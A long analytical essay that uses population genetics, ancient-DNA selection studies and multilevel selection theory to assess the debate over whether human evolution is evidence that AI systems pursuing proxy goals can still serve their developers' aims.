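If everyone has four surviving children, the population doubles, because each child has two parents and two children per person would be enough to replace them. But the variance in family size is zero, so I is also zero and there are no differences in family size for selection to act on. If half the people have four surviving children and the other half have none, the mean is two and the population stays the same size. Everyone is two away from the mean, so the variance is 4 and I = 4/2² = 1.

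| Surviving children | Mean | Variance | I | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Doubles |
| Half have 0, half have 8 | 4 | 16 | 1 | Doubles |
| Half have 0, half have 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Constant |
| Half have 0, half have 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Halves |

Doubling the size of every family doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so Crow's index, I, doesn't change. Cannell says that selection requires some individuals to fail to reproduce, which is consistent with the index. But this makes it harder to defend his use of headcount as a measure of evolutionary success. If no couple can raise more than four children, the population grows fastest when every couple raises four, and then there is no selection.

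Crow's index, I, is an upper limit on selection. Differences in family size change allele shares through selection only to the extent that alleles cause them, and most have other causes, such as accidents, money or meeting the right person. Even if everyone had identical prospects, chance would make some families larger than others. When births are independent events, the variance from chance equals the mean, so I = 1/mean. I is then 0.25 when people average four surviving children and 0.5 when they average two. A fall in birth rates can therefore double the index even if no allele has a larger effect on family size.

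The genetic part is harder to measure. *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance* (Matheson, Hernández and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by simulating whole genomes in which each new person has between 2 and 10 new harmful mutations on average. In the simulations, two people typically differ in fitness by 15–40%. If fitness roughly follows a bell curve, this is a variance of about 0.02 to 0.13 on Crow's scale. That would be substantial selection, mostly against harmful mutations, but it is well below the 0.5 that chance alone produces in a stable population. Nobody has checked this estimate against counts of people's children.

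### What growth does change

Growth does favour one group, people who have children earlier. Suppose two women each raise two children, one at the age of 20 and the other at 30. If the population grows by 2% a year, the second woman's children join a population that is e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 times as large, so her ten-year delay multiplies her proportional contribution by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. In a population that shrinks by 2% a year, the same delay multiplies it by 1.22, and in a constant population it makes no difference.

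This qualifies the claim that shared growth always cancels. The calculation for one generation of selection assumed that both types take the same time to reproduce. If each copy of an allele leaves R copies in the next generation, and all births come when the parents are T years old, its growth rate per year is

r = ln R / T.

If carriers of one allele have children at 20 and carriers of another have them at 30, neither allele grows in number while R = 1 for both. If a medicine then doubles everyone's surviving offspring, the first allele grows by about 3.5% a year and the second by 2.3%, so the first gains share even though the medicine helped every family equally. If a disaster halves R instead, the first allele shrinks faster and loses share.

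Delayed parenthood has probably had only a small effect on fitness for most of human history. World population grew by an average of only about 0.07% a year over the past 10,000 years. At that rate, a ten-year delay in parenthood lowers fitness by 0.7%. Growth reached about 2% a year only briefly, around the 1960s. No common allele is likely to delay parenthood by ten years, and one that delayed it by six months would lower its carriers' fitness by 1% at that peak rate.

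Population growth also weakens drift and supplies new mutations, and *Has Human Evolution Stopped?* lists such changes among the reasons human evolution has sped up. By Haldane's approximation, a new mutation with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of escaping extinction in a stable population, but almost a 6% chance in one that grows by 1.86% a generation. Even a mutation with a 1% disadvantage has a chance of nearly 2% while the growth lasts. A larger population also produces more mutations. Hawks, Wang and colleagues (2007), in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution*, used this larger supply to help explain why selection seemed to have accelerated greatly during the last 40,000 years. Most new mutations are not beneficial, however. Gao and Keinan (2014), in *High burden of private mutations due to explosive human population growth*, found that newly sequenced people have more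 previously unseen variants than models without recent growth can explain. Ewing and Jensen (2014), in *Distinguishing neutral from deleterious mutations in growing populations*, cite Keinan and Clark's earlier work for the expectation that growth produces an excess of both neutral and harmful rare variants. The excess by itself is therefore a sign of growth rather than of positive selection.

### Lactase persistence

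Most mammals gradually lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after weaning, but many people keep it for life, a trait called lactase persistence. In Europe, the main cause is an allele with a one-letter DNA change near *LCT*, the gene for the enzyme that breaks down lactose. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009), in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, report that this allele was very rare or absent in the first farmers of central Europe. It now has a frequency of about 72% in a British reference sample, according to *An approximate full-likelihood method for inferring selection and allele frequency trajectories*.

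Shared growth can't explain this, but migration might, if people who already had the allele moved in and replaced those who didn't. Geneticists therefore look for other evidence. A new mutation arises on a single chromosome, surrounded by that chromosome's DNA sequence. Over generations, recombination replaces parts of that sequence with DNA from other chromosomes. If an allele is common but most carriers still have the same long stretch of DNA around it, the allele must have spread faster than recombination could break up the stretch. Itan and colleagues describe this pattern around the lactase allele. Another approach is to model movement and selection together. *Modeling the spatiotemporal spread of beneficial alleles using ancient genomes* does this with 1,332 ancient individuals, with separate estimates for the periods before and after 5,000 years ago.

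Estimates of the strength of selection vary widely. The British study puts the selection coefficient at 1.6%, close to an earlier estimate of 1.8% from ancient DNA. *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation* gives 2.5% for Finns, with a range from 0.3% to 19%, and cites an older study's estimate of 9% to 19%. In the simple model with one gene copy per individual, an allele with a 1.6% advantage takes about 350 generations, or nearly 9,000 years, to rise from 1% to 72%. With a 9% advantage, it takes 64 generations, or less than 2,000 years.

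*Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele (T-13910)* found lactase persistence in 72% of a sample of medieval German skeletons, against 71–80% of people in Germany and Austria today. The rise therefore seems to have ended by AD 1200, and the study dates the selection to between 3000 BC and then. This 72% is a share of people, not of gene copies like the British 72%. Because one copy is enough for the trait, the German figure implies that about 47% of gene copies were the new allele. If the allele was at 1% in 3000 BC, reaching 47% by AD 1200 required an advantage of about 3% a generation.

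An average of 1.6% and a period at 3% are compatible if the strength of selection varied over time. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) infer that selection on the allele was strong until about 100 generations ago and then declined, with several lines of evidence for little or none in recent times. Nearly all of the growth from a few million people to eight billion came during those last 100 generations, when selection on this allele, the best-known case in humans, was already weakening.

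The cause of the selection may have had little to do with growth either. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed, Davey-Smith and colleagues, 2022) mapped milk use over 9,000 years from about 7,000 fat residues in pottery from more than 550 sites. Europeans used milk widely from the first farmers onwards, but the amount they used was a relatively poor guide to when and where selection was strong. Population fluctuations, settlement density and the use of wild animals, which the paper treats as signs of famine and exposure to disease, gave a better fit. Undigested lactose can cause diarrhoea, which is dangerous to someone already starving. The University of Bristol's *Famine and disease drove the evolution of lactose tolerance in Europe* explains that under such conditions people without the allele would have been more likely to die before or during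 their reproductive years.

If this is right, the allele became more common mainly in hard times, through the deaths of people who lacked it. A better statistical fit doesn't prove the cause, and the evidence of famine is indirect. But milk can clearly feed a population without any change in this allele's frequency. Dairying is widespread on the Mongolian steppe, where lactose tolerance has never been common. Callaway (2022), in *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, reports that researchers still need to explain how this is possible.

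### Searching thousands of ancient genomes

Lactase persistence is only one trait. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, searched the whole genome for similar changes. They used DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and its neighbours in the Near East, who lived over a span of 18,000 years, and compared it with DNA from 6,438 people of recent times. For each of 9.7 million variants they fitted the equation

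ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + s · t + g.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the allele's odds, which changes at a steady rate when selection is constant. On the right, α sets the general level, t is time and g is the part that a person's genetic relationship to everyone else in the sample can explain. The test is whether adding s · t improves the prediction. Population size doesn't appear in the equation. Akbari and colleagues measure time in units of two generations, so an s of 1% in their equation shifts the odds by about 0.5% a generation, half as fast as the 1% in the table of four alleles.

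The g term accounts for different groups growing at different rates. If a region has 10% farmers and 90% hunter-gatherers, and an allele's frequency is 50% in the farmers and 10% in the hunter-gatherers, its overall frequency is 14%. If the farmers multiply until they make up 60% of the people, the overall frequency rises to 34%, although the frequency within each group has not changed. This effect can be badly misleading. For example, alleles that predict height seemed to have changed in frequency over time with overwhelming statistical significance, but the signal disappeared after a correction for ancestry.

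Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome where they estimated a probability above 99% of directional selection, which consistently shifts an allele's frequency in one direction. The median strength of selection was 0.86%. With a looser threshold, they counted 7,689 candidates outside the HLA region of immune genes, and they expect about half to be real. Genes that affect blood, immunity and inflammation were heavily over-represented among the strong signals.

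The frequencies of several alleles changed direction while the population was growing. A variant of the gene *TYK2* that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. Another allele, which predicts baldness in men, dropped from about 50% to 20% over the past 7,000 years. The region's population must have grown by much more than a factor of 2.5 in that time, so there are almost certainly more copies of the baldness allele today than when its frequency began to fall. It is a real but less extreme counterpart to the allele that fell from 10% to 0.2%.

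It is uncertain how many of the 479 signals will hold up. Akbari and colleagues confirmed only 18 of the 38 places outside HLA that earlier scans had reported as significant, and they attribute most of the failures to population mixing that the earlier methods had not fully corrected for. Their own raw scores were far too high, so they calibrated their threshold in an unusual way. Variants with higher scores were more likely to affect some measured trait in living people, up to a plateau, and they set the threshold where the plateau began. This worked in their simulations, and population mixing alone didn't produce the pattern.

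Colbran and colleagues found far fewer signals. They tested 7,244 people from five regions of the world and report 24 significant places in the genome for Europe, four for East Asia, three for the Americas and none for South Asia or Africa. They think the difference comes mainly from the choice of threshold. They agree that many more variants with selection coefficients below 1% were probably under selection, but consider it unresolved how accurately anyone can identify them. Their method would detect a coefficient of 2% only about half the time even in Europe, where the data are best, so the lack of signals in Africa doesn't show that selection was absent there.

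The anthropologist John Hawks writes in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that the most controversial part of the study concerns traits that depend on many genes. Akbari and colleagues added up the alleles that predict a trait today and found that the totals had shifted over 10,000 years towards lighter skin, less body fat and more years of schooling. There were no schools for most of that time, so selection must have acted on something else that the same alleles influence, and nobody knows what. Most of the shift in the schooling alleles happened more than 2,000 years ago, and in Iceland it reversed during the last century.

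Even if every signal is real, directional selection explains little of how human allele shares have changed. Akbari and colleagues attribute only about 2% of the change to it, and the rest to drift and fluctuating selection. The extra mutations in a large population cannot explain most of the signals either, because at most a third look like new mutations that selection has favoured since they arose. The others are mainly older alleles that became useful or harmful when conditions changed, as they did with farming, crowding and new diseases.

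### How many people did the winning alleles add?

Hawks offers a better argument for connecting selection with population size. He writes that "selection in a growing population is not zero-sum", because an allele can gain share by adding descendants without taking any from other people. Herders with the lactase allele left more descendants at some times and places, which is partly why herding populations grew. So he regards selection as one of the causes of population history.

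This is true of some alleles, but it can't be true of most of them to any great extent. In the one-copy model, an allele that rises from 10% to 20% purely by adding carriers makes the population 12.5% larger than it would otherwise have been. If each of the 479 selected alleles had added a total of only 2% over the 10,000 years, and their effects multiplied, the population would have grown about 13,000-fold, compared with actual growth of about 1,600-fold worldwide. Most of the advantage must therefore have come at the expense of people with other alleles, or have made up for losses from new diseases and diets. For example, an allele that protects against a new plague can spread quickly while the population only recovers to its former size.

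Hawks doesn't think alleles caused most of the growth either. He thinks people's choices to stay in growing societies, put up with their drawbacks and let outsiders join mattered most. Alleles that happened to be slightly more common among the people who made those choices would have spread with them.

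## Shares of which population, humans or all life

The last section used shares of the human gene pool, which don't change when growth reaches everyone equally. Cannell could choose a larger pool. If it includes the other great apes, human population growth raises the share of every allele that only humans carry, and a frequency measure starts to give the same result as his headcount.

### Widening the pool

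The table uses illustrative figures to follow an allele that every human carries and no other species does. It uses the same five million and eight billion humans as before, and assumes one million other great apes at both dates, though there are probably somewhat fewer today and were probably more when farming began. The bottom row replaces the apes with the 10²⁸ ocean bacteria mentioned earlier.

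| Pool | Carriers' share 10,000 years ago | Carriers' share today |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 100% | 100% |
| Humans and other great apes | 83% | 99.99% |
| Humans and ocean bacteria | 5 × 10⁻²² | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

In both of the larger pools, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers has risen 1,600-fold. Among apes, the carriers' share has risen by only 17 percentage points, because humans were already the majority when farming began. If the count had begun with 100,000 humans, the carriers' share would have started at 9%.

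This gain applies to only a small part of the genome. Most human DNA is the same in the other great apes. Where all of them have the same letter as humans, that letter's share of the pool is 100% at both dates. An allele that makes up 10% of human copies and is absent from other apes goes from 8.3% of the pool to just under 10%, and human growth alone can't raise it above 10%. If the pool includes bacteria, it is often unclear what total to measure the share against, because many human genes have no matching place in a bacterium's genome.

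In *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Gardner (2015) calls the collection within which selection acts its *arena*. Relative fitness is fitness divided by the arena's average, so it depends on which arena is chosen. By convention, the arena of natural selection is a biological population and the unit is the individual organism. Cannell changes both when he compares whole species. This is mathematically valid, because the calculation works for any two collections in which each member of the later one has a parent in the earlier one. But a calculation about all great apes may still reveal little about the selection that shaped human brains.

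### Change between groups and change within them

George Price, an American who worked on evolutionary theory in London, found an equation that separates the two kinds of change. For an allele in a population made up of groups, *The Price equation program* (2018) gives it as

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w · Δp).

Here p is the allele's frequency in one group, Δp is the change in that frequency, and w is the group's growth relative to the average. The left-hand side is the change in the allele's frequency across all groups combined. The covariance Cov(w, p) is positive if groups with more of the allele grow faster. E is an average over the groups, weighted by their starting size. The first term on the right is the change due to selection between groups, and the second is the change due to selection within them.

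Suppose an allele makes its carriers help everyone in their group, even though this does them some harm. There are two groups of 100, and the allele is common in one and rare in the other.

| Group | Size before | Size after | Helpers before | Helpers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly helpers | 100 | 150 | 80% | 78% |
| Few helpers | 100 | 50 | 20% | 18% |
| Both together | 200 | 200 | 50% | 63% |

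The relative growth of the groups is 1.5 and 0.5, so the two terms are

Cov(w, p) = ½ · 1.5 · 0.8 + ½ · 0.5 · 0.2 − 0.5 = +0.15,

E(w · Δp) = ½ · 1.5 · (−0.02) + ½ · 0.5 · (−0.02) = −0.02.

They add up to +0.13, the rise from 50% to 63%. Helpers lose share within each group but gain overall because the group with more of them grows so much faster.

Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox. In a well-known example, women were much less likely than men to be admitted to graduate school at the University of California at Berkeley, because they tended to apply to the departments with the lowest admission rates. Within individual departments, the gap disappeared. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson compared the evolution of altruism to this case, but Gardner thinks the comparison is poor. Altruists make their groups grow, whereas women supposedly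 did not cause those departments' low admission rates.

The Berkeley case is a better comparison for most of the DNA that only humans have. A DNA letter that every human carries but that has no effect on the body has gained as much share among the great apes as a letter that helps build the brain. The equation measures how much the share changed, but identifying which letters caused the change takes other evidence.

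With species as the groups, the equation also shows how the two kinds of success differ. The first table's allele rose from 83% to 99.99% of the great-ape pool entirely through change between species, since every human carried it throughout. If an allele absent from other apes rises from 1% to 50% among humans over the same period, its share of the pool rises by about 49 percentage points, nearly all from change within the human species. The growth of the human population relative to other apes contributes less than 0.2 points.

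Cannell and TekhneMakre therefore need to know how much of the selection that built human brains acted between species. If most of it did, a species' success is a reasonable measure of what selection favoured. If nearly all of it acted within one species at a time, the relevant pool is that species' own gene pool, and growth in the species' numbers doesn't by itself change an allele's share of it.

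### Why selection between groups is usually weak

Selection has more effect when the things it acts on differ more. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) uses this to work out when two opposed levels of selection balance. Let r be the fraction of the total variance that lies among groups. If s_a is the intensity of selection among groups and s_w its intensity within them, the two cancel when

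s_a · r = −s_w · (1 − r).

In the helper example, the variance among groups is 0.3² = 0.09 and the total variance is 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, so r = 0.36. Few real groups differ as much as groups with 80% and 20% helpers. If groups of 100 form at random, their averages have a hundredth of the variance of individuals, so r = 0.01, and selection among groups has to be 99 times as intense as selection within them to balance it. The website Frozen Evolution makes the same point about populations, whose averages vary less than their members do.

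Fisher had two other reasons to doubt that selection among species achieves much. There are far fewer closely related species competing with one another than there are individuals in each species, and a species lasts vastly longer than an individual. He allowed that sexual reproduction might be an exception. Williams accepted that selection between groups could happen, but argued that biologists should not use it to explain a trait that selection between individuals can explain.

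John Maynard Smith worked out a case in which group selection might succeed. He imagined mice in haystacks, each stack settled by a single pregnant female. Aggressive mice replace timid ones in any stack that has both, but a stack with only timid mice sends out more young. At the end of the season all the mice mix and mate, and pregnant females settle new stacks. Timidity can last only if stacks stay well isolated and often start with only timid mice. He later expressed this condition as a limit on migration. A group taken over by selfish individuals must spread selfishness to fewer than one other group, on average, before it dies out. The earlier estimate for gene A, about five migrants with a 20% chance each, is the same limit.

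In more recent models, groups can form by themselves. In *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, individuals gather into colonies, and selection within colonies tends to work against altruism. Altruism can then evolve only if selection among colonies offsets this.

*Price's equation made clear* concludes that group selection and kin selection are different ways of describing one process, and that decades of fierce debate between their supporters were largely about nothing. The fraction r is equivalent to relatedness in Hamilton's theory, so selection among groups matters most when the groups consist of close relatives. Describing evolution by groups doesn't change which alleles spread, so Cannell can't add group selection to ordinary selection as an extra force.

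Unlike haystack populations, species don't interbreed, which helps Cannell's case because they can differ completely at many places in the genome. At a place where every human has one letter and every chimpanzee another, all the variance is among species and r = 1. Low variance is then no obstacle, but time still is, as Fisher pointed out. If a species takes a million years to split or die out, that is about 40,000 human generations. If an allele helps the species but reduces its carriers' fitness by 0.1%, its odds would be multiplied by 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, before selection among species had completed a single round. Selection among species has a much better chance of spreading traits that selection within species favours or doesn't affect.

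Gardner argues that selection between groups is common, but that groups evolve to look designed for their own success only if there is almost no selection within them. Cloning or mechanisms that suppress competition between members can achieve this. Where members do compete, a trait like gene A can spread. This is a problem for Cannell, who insists that individuals must differ in reproductive success for a species to evolve. Under Gardner's condition, this competition means we cannot assume that the human species is designed to maximise its numbers.

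### Evolution in general and evolution in one lineage

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre distinguishes two processes that people call evolution. "General Evolution" is the tendency of any pattern that makes itself more common to become dominant, whether it is a gene, an organism or an idea that people like to repeat. A "Lineage Evolution" is the history of one living species, from the first life form through each of its ancestor species. The Lineage Evolutions of humans and gorillas are identical up to the point where their ancestors separated.

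He reads Cannell as claiming that humanity as a whole is well aligned with General Evolution because humans are a pattern with very many copies. He replies that General Evolution is the wrong process to consider, because the "vast majority" of the optimisation that designed humans happened in the human lineage. At each step, selection kept genes that built organisms good at making those genes more common in the next generation. TekhneMakre later adds that General Evolution is so weak that it hardly makes sense to call anything aligned or misaligned with it.

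He applies the same reasoning to AI. Developers have many wishes about the future, but a system is shaped by the criterion that they, or their training algorithm, use from day to day to decide which changes to keep. A system could do well by that criterion at every step and still not share the developers' wider wishes.

Cannell doesn't dispute that much of the selection on brains happened within species, but he considers it irrelevant to how well humans have done. By analogy, most innovation in large companies may come from competition among their own staff, but the companies still largely aim for profit.

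Employees who compete for promotion do not automatically raise profits, and some get ahead by taking credit for other people's work. Managers limit this by rewarding staff who help the business and dismissing those who harm it, which is a form of Gardner's suppression of competition. For the analogy to hold, species would need similar controls, but they have no managers. Genes that enforce fair play sometimes evolve, such as defences against gene drives, but they spread because they benefit their carriers. Where selection happens can therefore affect what it favours, so Cannell can't treat it as a secondary detail.

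Cannell also argues that selection acts at many levels at once, from species to regional populations to individuals, and on "complete gene packages" rather than single genes. Sexual reproduction breaks up an individual's package every generation, but the package that makes a human rather than a chimpanzee stays together because the two species no longer interbreed. His description therefore fits selection between species better than selection between people, though it doesn't show how strong selection between species is.

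### Lineages with many descendants

TekhneMakre complained that Cannell chose the goal after seeing the result. Another commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* replied that humans aren't the first species to multiply. Some species have always left more descendants than others, such as the ancestor of all mammals or of all eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The commenter regards this selection between species as a constant and significant force in the history of life, but grants that more selection happens within species.

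This is a good answer to the charge that selection among species is an invention to flatter humans, because such selection was happening before humans existed. But the commenter's examples are about leaving descendant *species*, and Cannell counts individuals. The ancestor of all mammals may never have been numerous, but it matters because its line kept splitting and some of the branches survived.

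Gardner discusses this ambiguity for groups in general, with an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha. Groups A and B each produce twelve offspring, but A's offspring form four groups of three, while B's form three groups of four. The two are equally successful if we count individuals, but A is more successful if we count groups. Gardner proposes weighting all offspring by their *reproductive value*, their expected genetic contribution to the distant future. Both ways of counting then give the same answer.

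Humans do well if we count individuals. If we count species, the population boom of the past 10,000 years has added none, and the human branch has shrunk since 100,000 years ago, when several other kinds of human, including the Neanderthals, were alive. If we measure reproductive value, the result depends on how long humanity lasts and what comes after it, which nobody can tell from the present population. Gardner's treatment of cancer shows how much the long-term outcome can matter. Most tumours multiply rapidly but contribute nothing to later generations of the animal, so he doesn't count their growth as natural selection in the strict sense. The facial tumour of Tasmanian devils is an exception because it spreads between animals through bites and could survive indefinitely.

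### What fossils show about selection between species

Selection among species leaves evidence mostly in the form of species counts. In *Approaches to Macroevolution*, Jablonski (2017) uses *species sorting* for any difference in how often species split or die out that comes from their own biology. The cause may be a trait of individual organisms, such as body size or diet, but selection on species in the strict sense requires a trait of the species as a whole.

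His main example of such a trait is geographic range, the area in which a species lives. It meets Lewontin's three conditions for selection at any level. Ranges vary, they are in a sense heritable because related species have more similar ranges than chance would produce, and species with wide ranges tend to survive longer, whichever features of the animals made their ranges wide. Among the clams and other bivalves on the two coasts of North America, range size several million years ago helps predict which species survived, and the different histories of the two coasts otherwise look chaotic.

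Other evidence comes from hoofed mammals in Europe and North America, whose maximum size increased over time. Individual lineages generally did not get larger, so Jablonski attributes a key role to differences in which species appeared and disappeared. Trends in body form can thus come from sorting among species, the kind of process Cannell's argument about brains depends on. Statistical studies that divide the effects between levels have also found that the species level plays a significant role, though not the only one. Jablonski says these methods need more work.

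Jablonski argues that each higher level of the hierarchy tends to change more slowly. Sorting among species is generally too slow to build a complex adaptation such as a wing, but it may determine how many species have wings. The human brain is at least as complex as a wing. If he is right, selection among individuals built it, and selection among species could at most have influenced which large-brained lineages survived.

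Fossil skulls of human ancestors and their relatives seem to fit this. Most of the increase in brain size appears to have happened within lineages, with a smaller part due to the later disappearance of species with smaller brains. The split is uncertain because it depends on how researchers sort a limited number of skulls into species. The pattern still supports TekhneMakre's claim about where most of the design work was done, though "vast majority" may be too strong for brain size.

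None of this evidence suggests that selection among species favours large populations as such. Population size probably has some connection to it, since species with wide ranges often have many members, and species with many members are harder to wipe out. But a trait can increase the number of species without increasing the number of individuals. Jablonski describes a trade-off in which traits that make species split more often also tend to make them die out more often. Groups with such traits gain and lose species quickly, while others change little. Only a few groups escape the trade-off, and they can become especially rich in species.

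### One boom in one species

Human brains reached roughly their present size well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. For most of the time their brains were growing, human ancestors were probably no more numerous than some other apes are now. Selection among species may have helped those ancestors survive while their relatives died out, but it acted on species with small populations. The human population grew to eight billion much too late to have influenced that selection.

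The boom is also very short on the timescale of this kind of selection. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, and 10,000 years is about 1% of that. To test whether a trait helps species survive, researchers compare many species that have it with many that don't, as they have done for the ranges of bivalves. Only one living species has a human brain, so researchers can't tell how much of that species' success is luck. Jablonski notes that chance matters more among the few species of a typical group than among the many individuals of a population, although some palaeontologists think its effects among species are minor.

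Humans have hunted other apes and cleared their forests, so part of the gain in the wider pool came from competition between species. But the advantage that let people do this came largely from tools and farming, which spread by teaching. Human and chimpanzee populations differ in millions of DNA letters, and human numbers were low for most of the time that those differences existed. If the differences alone were enough to produce billions of people, the boom should have begun much earlier.

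## What remains of the optimist argument under each measure

Even if tools and farming produced most of the growth in the human population, optimists can still argue that inherited drives led people to develop and use them. Their argument has five steps, where F stands for whatever evolution selected for.

1. Evolution selected human ancestors for F.
2. Human brains pursue proxies for F, such as food, sex and affection, rather than F itself.
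3. The world that people have made by pursuing those proxies scores high on F.
4. So a selection process can get a high score on F from minds that pursue only proxies.
5. So developers may get what they want from AI systems that pursue only proxies.

Step 4 follows only if F means the same thing in steps 1 and 3.

### The argument with three values of F

If F is population size, step 3 is true and step 1 is the problem. Selection within a species can favour an allele that shrinks the population, like gene A, and can fail to favour one that would let it grow, like the allele for thrift. Selection among species might favour large populations, but human ancestors were few while their brains were evolving. Without step 1, the argument shows only that a species with proxy drives became very powerful and hasn't died out so far.

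If F is allele share, step 1 is true, but step 3 can't be assessed for the species as a whole, because average relative fitness is always 1. The optimist therefore can't reach step 4, and the pessimist can't claim that humanity scored badly either.

If F is persistence, as Katja Grace proposes in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, step 1 is true only in the sense that whatever lasts is still around. One reply to her post calls this group selection under another name and points out that Price's equation has no term for total existence. Step 3 is premature, because *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. Grace's case depends mostly on a forecast that humanity may spread to other stars.

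| F | Did selection favour it? | Does today's world score high? | Were proxies enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Sometimes, as a by-product | Yes | Enough to avoid extinction so far |
| Allele share | Yes | The species has no score | Depends on what individuals do |
| Persistence | Only because what lasts is still here | Too early to tell | Unknown |

None of these three measures gives humans a score near zero, so Cannell's challenge to name one that does has not been met. But a score above zero supports only a weaker version of step 4, in which proxies don't necessarily lead to disaster.

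Step 5 also needs a reason to expect AI to turn out like humans. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell compares the genome, which sets up a brain before it learns, to the short program that sets up an AI system before it trains. Researchers copy and recombine the programs that work, much as selection spreads successful genes, but faster. He concludes that technology should do about as well with AI as evolution did with brains.

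A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* pointed out that organisms stay roughly in line with genetic fitness automatically, because those that leave more offspring replace those that leave fewer, but nothing similar moves AI systems toward human ethics. Cannell replied that ideas also compete, and that the people who build AI have values shaped by thousands of years of cultural evolution. Those values give developers decent intentions, but the designs that spread will be the ones researchers and customers find useful, which may not be safe.

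### Do people take the chances they have?

Under the allele-share measure, the test is whether individuals pass up chances to spread their genes. TekhneMakre argues that they do. He says that men are rarely keen to donate sperm and that many couples who could raise children avoid pregnancy. He is also revolted by the idea of a humanity made up entirely of copies of himself. He hopes the era in which DNA copies itself will end, and he imagines others hope so too.

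Sperm donation is the clearest case because it takes so little effort: a man only has to fill in a form and give a sample to apply. If a man with two children fathers ten more through a sperm bank, he has six times as many children and doesn't have to raise the extra ten. However, one participant in the debate who looked into sperm banks reported that they accept only 1–10% of applicants, and that customers then pass over many of the men accepted. But even if a bank accepts one applicant in twenty, and each accepted donor fathers ten children, applying adds half a child on average, which is a 25% gain for a man with two children.

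Contraception is weaker evidence, because a couple who delay a birth may be protecting the children they already have, and a smaller family can leave more descendants in the long run. But parents who wanted to maximise their genetic contribution would choose many poor and unhappy children over two happy ones if that led to more grandchildren. Most parents would be appalled by the suggestion, so they seem to value their children's happiness for its own sake.

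Soares tests motives in a similar way in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating module that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. The person would also adjust your attractiveness so that potential partners won't mind the change. Someone who cared only about genetic fitness would accept. Soares would refuse, and he expects that other people's objections would also have nothing to do with how many descendants they'd have. He grants that no small change to human psychology would greatly raise a person's fitness, since evolution would probably have found it already.

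Cannell counters that some people do try hard to have many descendants. TekhneMakre accepts several examples but considers such people very rare: the most prolific sperm donors, women who freely choose to have a dozen children, Genghis Khan, and Donald Cline, a fertility doctor who secretly used his own sperm on patients. They disagree about Elon Musk, who has many children. Cannell thinks Musk shows that the brain can push someone towards high fitness without a conscious plan. TekhneMakre agrees that something in people tracks how many children they have, but asks how many more Musk could have had by donating sperm.

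Dynastic ambition is harder to classify. Cannell cites the nobility's talk of bloodlines and imagines a Sumerian of 1000 BC who lived for the success of his children and kin. Such a person would want something close to genetic fitness. But noble families in Europe often left the whole estate to one son and sent younger children into the church, which protected the family's name and land but meant fewer grandchildren. These families may still have gained genetically over several centuries, so this evidence slightly favours Cannell.

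Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a "maximiser". *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a rebuttal to Soares, counted anyone making their best attempt, even a mediocre one that relies on proxies. Many parents meet that standard, but hardly anybody meets Soares's stricter one. The essay's author later withdrew it, having become unsure what a maximiser was. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* (2023), by Kaj Sotala, takes a middle position. Most people still want children and plan for them, and Sotala gives this more weight than low birth rates, which are recent and may not last.

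Cannell's main reply is still that unequal success is how selection works, whatever the reasons for it. He quotes a line from *Star Wars*, "Do. Or do not. There is no try." TekhneMakre, however, thinks the question is entirely about what people try to do.

However, differences between individuals can't explain why sperm banks pay donors. If men varied widely around a strong average desire to spread their genes, enough of them would want to donate that banks could charge them for the opportunity. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that people compete much harder for promotions and places at elite universities than to donate sperm. TekhneMakre therefore has the stronger argument about individuals, although his evidence shows only that people don't maximise their genes' share. Most people still have some children, and many want them badly.

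### Avoiding extinction and approaching the maximum

Both sides agree that humans are neither extinct nor maximising their fitness. Much of their disagreement is about which of those facts should be used to judge evolutionary success.

In an exchange in the comments, Cannell eventually defines success as "not the doom scenario of extinction or near zero utility". He would count even a future with only some millions of humans, in biological bodies or detailed computer simulations, as a partial success. The other commenter guesses that if humans build AI that does what they want, the future will contain about 1% of the most that evolution could have "valued", and he calls that a failure. Cannell objects that nobody calls the world's richest people failures at being rich because they own $100 billion out of a conceivable $100 trillion. He says that at this point they may disagree only about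 terminology.

Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, saw the same pattern in his own exchange with Cannell. Cannell correctly stresses that the mismatch could have been much worse, since people might not have cared about their children at all, while Byrnes stresses, also correctly, that it could have been much smaller, since men might have paid their life savings to become sperm donors.

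The meaning of a maximum depends on the measure. Population size has no obvious maximum if people can settle other planets, so Cannell has reason to distrust measuring success as a fraction of one. An allele's share can't exceed 100%, and only one allele of a gene can reach that at a time. For individuals, the natural maximum is the best a person could do if everyone else behaved as before.

Cannell's standard is the right one for answering people who predict that AI will kill everybody, since, as he correctly notes, they don't merely predict a future with less than 1% of its possible value. But the standard is very low when applied to people. It would count a fall in the human population from eight billion to eight million, a 99.9% loss, as a partial success, and few people would find that forecast reassuring.

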